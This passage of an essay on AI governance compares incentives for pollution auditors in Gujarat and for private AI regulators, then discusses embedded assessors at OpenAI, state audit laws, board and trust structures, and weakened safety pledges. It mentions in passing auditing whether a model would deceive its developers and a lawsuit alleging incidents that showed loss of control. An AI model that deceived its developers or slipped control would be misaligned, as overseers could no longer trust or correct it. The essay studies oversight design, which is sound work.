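- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

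False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution for plants in the new one. This suggests that the old arrangement made auditors inaccurate, rather than that plants had hired dishonest ones.

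The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised. The auditors' reports also mattered because Gujarat's regulator could already close a plant or cut off its electricity, and the new system gave it accurate information to act on.

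AI companies, like the plants, want a favourable report, but their audits are harder to check. The experiment relied on a second engineer, who could measure the same chimney ten days later and show if the first reading was wrong. Nobody has an equally reliable way to check an auditor's finding about whether a model would deceive its developers.

### Paying auditors for vigilance

Paying auditors for each violation they find is meant to make them thorough, and in the inspection game a larger reward for each catch reduced cheating. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how this incentive can fail if companies see how careful an auditor is before deciding how to behave.

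In Bova and colleagues' model, governments license private regulators, and every AI company must hire one. A thorough regulator spends 1 point on good tools and staff, and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. A lax one spends nothing and catches none. The government can offer a *bounty* of 1.2 points for each unsafe company caught. Or it can offer a *vigilant incentive*, which pays every regulator 1.2 points but takes the money back from any that miss an unsafe company. The table shows what a regulator earns on average per company.

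| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The first row matters most because it describes companies that respond to oversight. A thorough regulator deters them, so it has nothing to catch, earns no bounty and would do better to be lax. Once it is lax, the companies become unsafe again. Under the vigilant scheme, a thorough regulator keeps its payment because nothing went wrong, while a lax one has to return it. The regulator therefore does better by being thorough, as long as the payment exceeds the 1 point that thoroughness requires.

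Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that copied their more successful peers. With bounties, the regulators became lax and companies behaved as if there were no regulation. With vigilant incentives, many but not all regulators became thorough. The last row of the table helps explain why some did not. If companies are safe anyway, a lax regulator earns 1.2 points for doing nothing, so regulators grow complacent until companies exploit it.

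Vigilant payments also do little to start reform in a market where every company is already unsafe. When two companies compete, a regulator keeps its payment only if it catches both, and with a 60% chance of catching each, it succeeds only 36% of the time. The payment would have to exceed about 2.8 points to make it worthwhile for the regulator to be thorough. Payments that large also encourage strict regulation where the risks are low, which slows companies down for no benefit.

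The scheme works only if the government can discover what a regulator missed. Auditors in Gujarat earned their accuracy pay in a similar way, by matching the engineers' readings whether or not the plant was breaking the law. In AI, the government might learn of a missed danger only after it has caused harm.

### Auditors inside AI companies

Current plans for AI auditing leave most control with the companies. In September 2026, leaders of the largest US developers signed an accord with President Trump that endorsed outside auditors. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding".

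In December, six of the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by 31 January 2027. A company that hires its own auditor can presumably decline to renew the contract, as Gujarat's plants could. Because the accord isn't law, an auditor can't use it to stop a release.

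OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see internal material including unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. Outside testers usually get much less access.

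But Apollo's assessors have narrower access than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

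The rules on publication are more encouraging. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo's team of six, which will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

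The assessors can't block a release, but they can embarrass the company if it ignores a serious problem, which puts real pressure on a company that sells to the public. The strength of that pressure depends on whether the assessors would publish something damaging at the risk of losing their access. The first evidence of this will come from their initial reports.

### Laws and fines

A company can lobby for a weaker regulator even though it can't dismiss one. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier version allowed up to 90 days. The White House had postponed signing that version because of concerns that it would hold back American companies competing with China. The final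 order is voluntary and states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, so the government can test a model but can't use the order to block its release.

Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such state requirement. If developers choose and pay these auditors, the evidence from Gujarat suggests that the state should at least re-check a random sample of their work.

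New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

Suppose that reporting an incident would lose a company a $10 million contract. If there is a 50% chance that the state would discover an unreported incident, the expected fine for staying silent is at most $500,000. A company that considered only these two amounts would stay silent. The fine has the same problem as a fixed penalty weight in training, because it stays the same while the money at stake grows with the industry.

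A company's reputation and the risk of being sued can also matter much more to it than the fine. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Courts, customers and journalists can act on a published incident report, so a reporting law may have more effect than its fines alone would.

### Boards, trusts and nonprofit control

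OpenAI's founders tried to use the company's ownership structure to restrain its commercial incentives. A nonprofit board with no duty to make money for investors controlled the business and could dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity, then pressured the board. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it did not control the investors' money or the employees' work that the company depended on.

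Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes how OpenAI was trying, by April 2025, to remove what remained of the nonprofit's control. It did not fully succeed, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors after the restructuring was completed in October 2025. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the nonprofit's safety and security committee can also halt a release. On paper, this is one of the strongest blocking powers at any AI company. The three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to this committee, among others.

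Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI before the 2023 crisis, chose a different structure. Their company has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, intended to have five independent trustees. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust owns a special share with no claim on profits, so the trustees gain nothing when the company makes more money. The share lets them elect and remove a majority of the board, but not dismiss the chief executive directly.

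The trust's position became more important in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so outside shareholders can't outvote them. This protects the company's mission from investors as long as the founders support it, but not from the founders themselves, who have large shareholdings of their own.

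The trust's majority may also be less secure than it looks. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust chooses three directors outright and other shareholders, including the founders, choose three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. Without that consent, the trust has three votes out of seven.

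Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, a founder and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* points out that Anthropic can place her there because the trust's power over the board exempts the company from the usual requirement for an independent committee. Oddly, a structure meant to restrain the company's leaders also exempts them from an ordinary check.

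Shareholders may be able to change Anthropic's trust without the trustees' consent. When the company introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could do so. Nobody yet knows how the trustees would behave in a serious conflict, because Anthropic has had no public conflict comparable to OpenAI's.

### Safety promises and competitors

A company can also restrain itself by publicly promising to stop under certain conditions. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but it dropped the promise in February 2026.

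Anthropic cited competition as its reason for easing its safety commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense to make one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its new policy document, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that under the new policy, Anthropic would not halt work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

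The argument is reasonable for one company, but the result is troubling if every company accepts it. Suppose three developers each promise to pause unless a rival has released a comparable model, and a fourth makes no promise. Once the fourth releases a comparable model, none of the other three has to pause. The promises then restrain the industry only as much as its least careful member restrains itself. Conitzer similarly worries that developers would keep repairing a system that shuts itself down, because each expects its rivals to carry on.

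OpenAI also loosened its safety framework. Georgetown Law notes that the April 2025 version removed mass manipulation from the risks OpenAI assesses before release. That version also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and externally reviewed risk reports in place of its old promise. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records goals it has completed or changed. One was to build an internal method that finds ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic reported completing this in October 2026, almost three months early. A public record makes it harder to drop a goal quietly, but Anthropic still chooses the goals and decides when it has met them. Holmström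 and Milgrom's argument applies here too, because a dated and measurable goal may draw effort away from safety work that is harder to measure.

Later that year, Anthropic slowed down though no rule required it to. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, it said it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it also delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks and will wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delays as costly.

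*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One rise in a share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors don't always punish caution. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can even encourage it. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This could work well for practices that recruits can see, such as publishing safety research, but it is less likely to stop a company from privately ignoring a tester's doubts.

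The executives who chose this pause can also end it. Amodei proposes laws that would require every leading developer to carry out risk assessments and testing and to limit the speed of AI-driven research. He has a commercial interest in rules that also slow his rivals, but they would remove the main reason his company gave for dropping its promise to pause.
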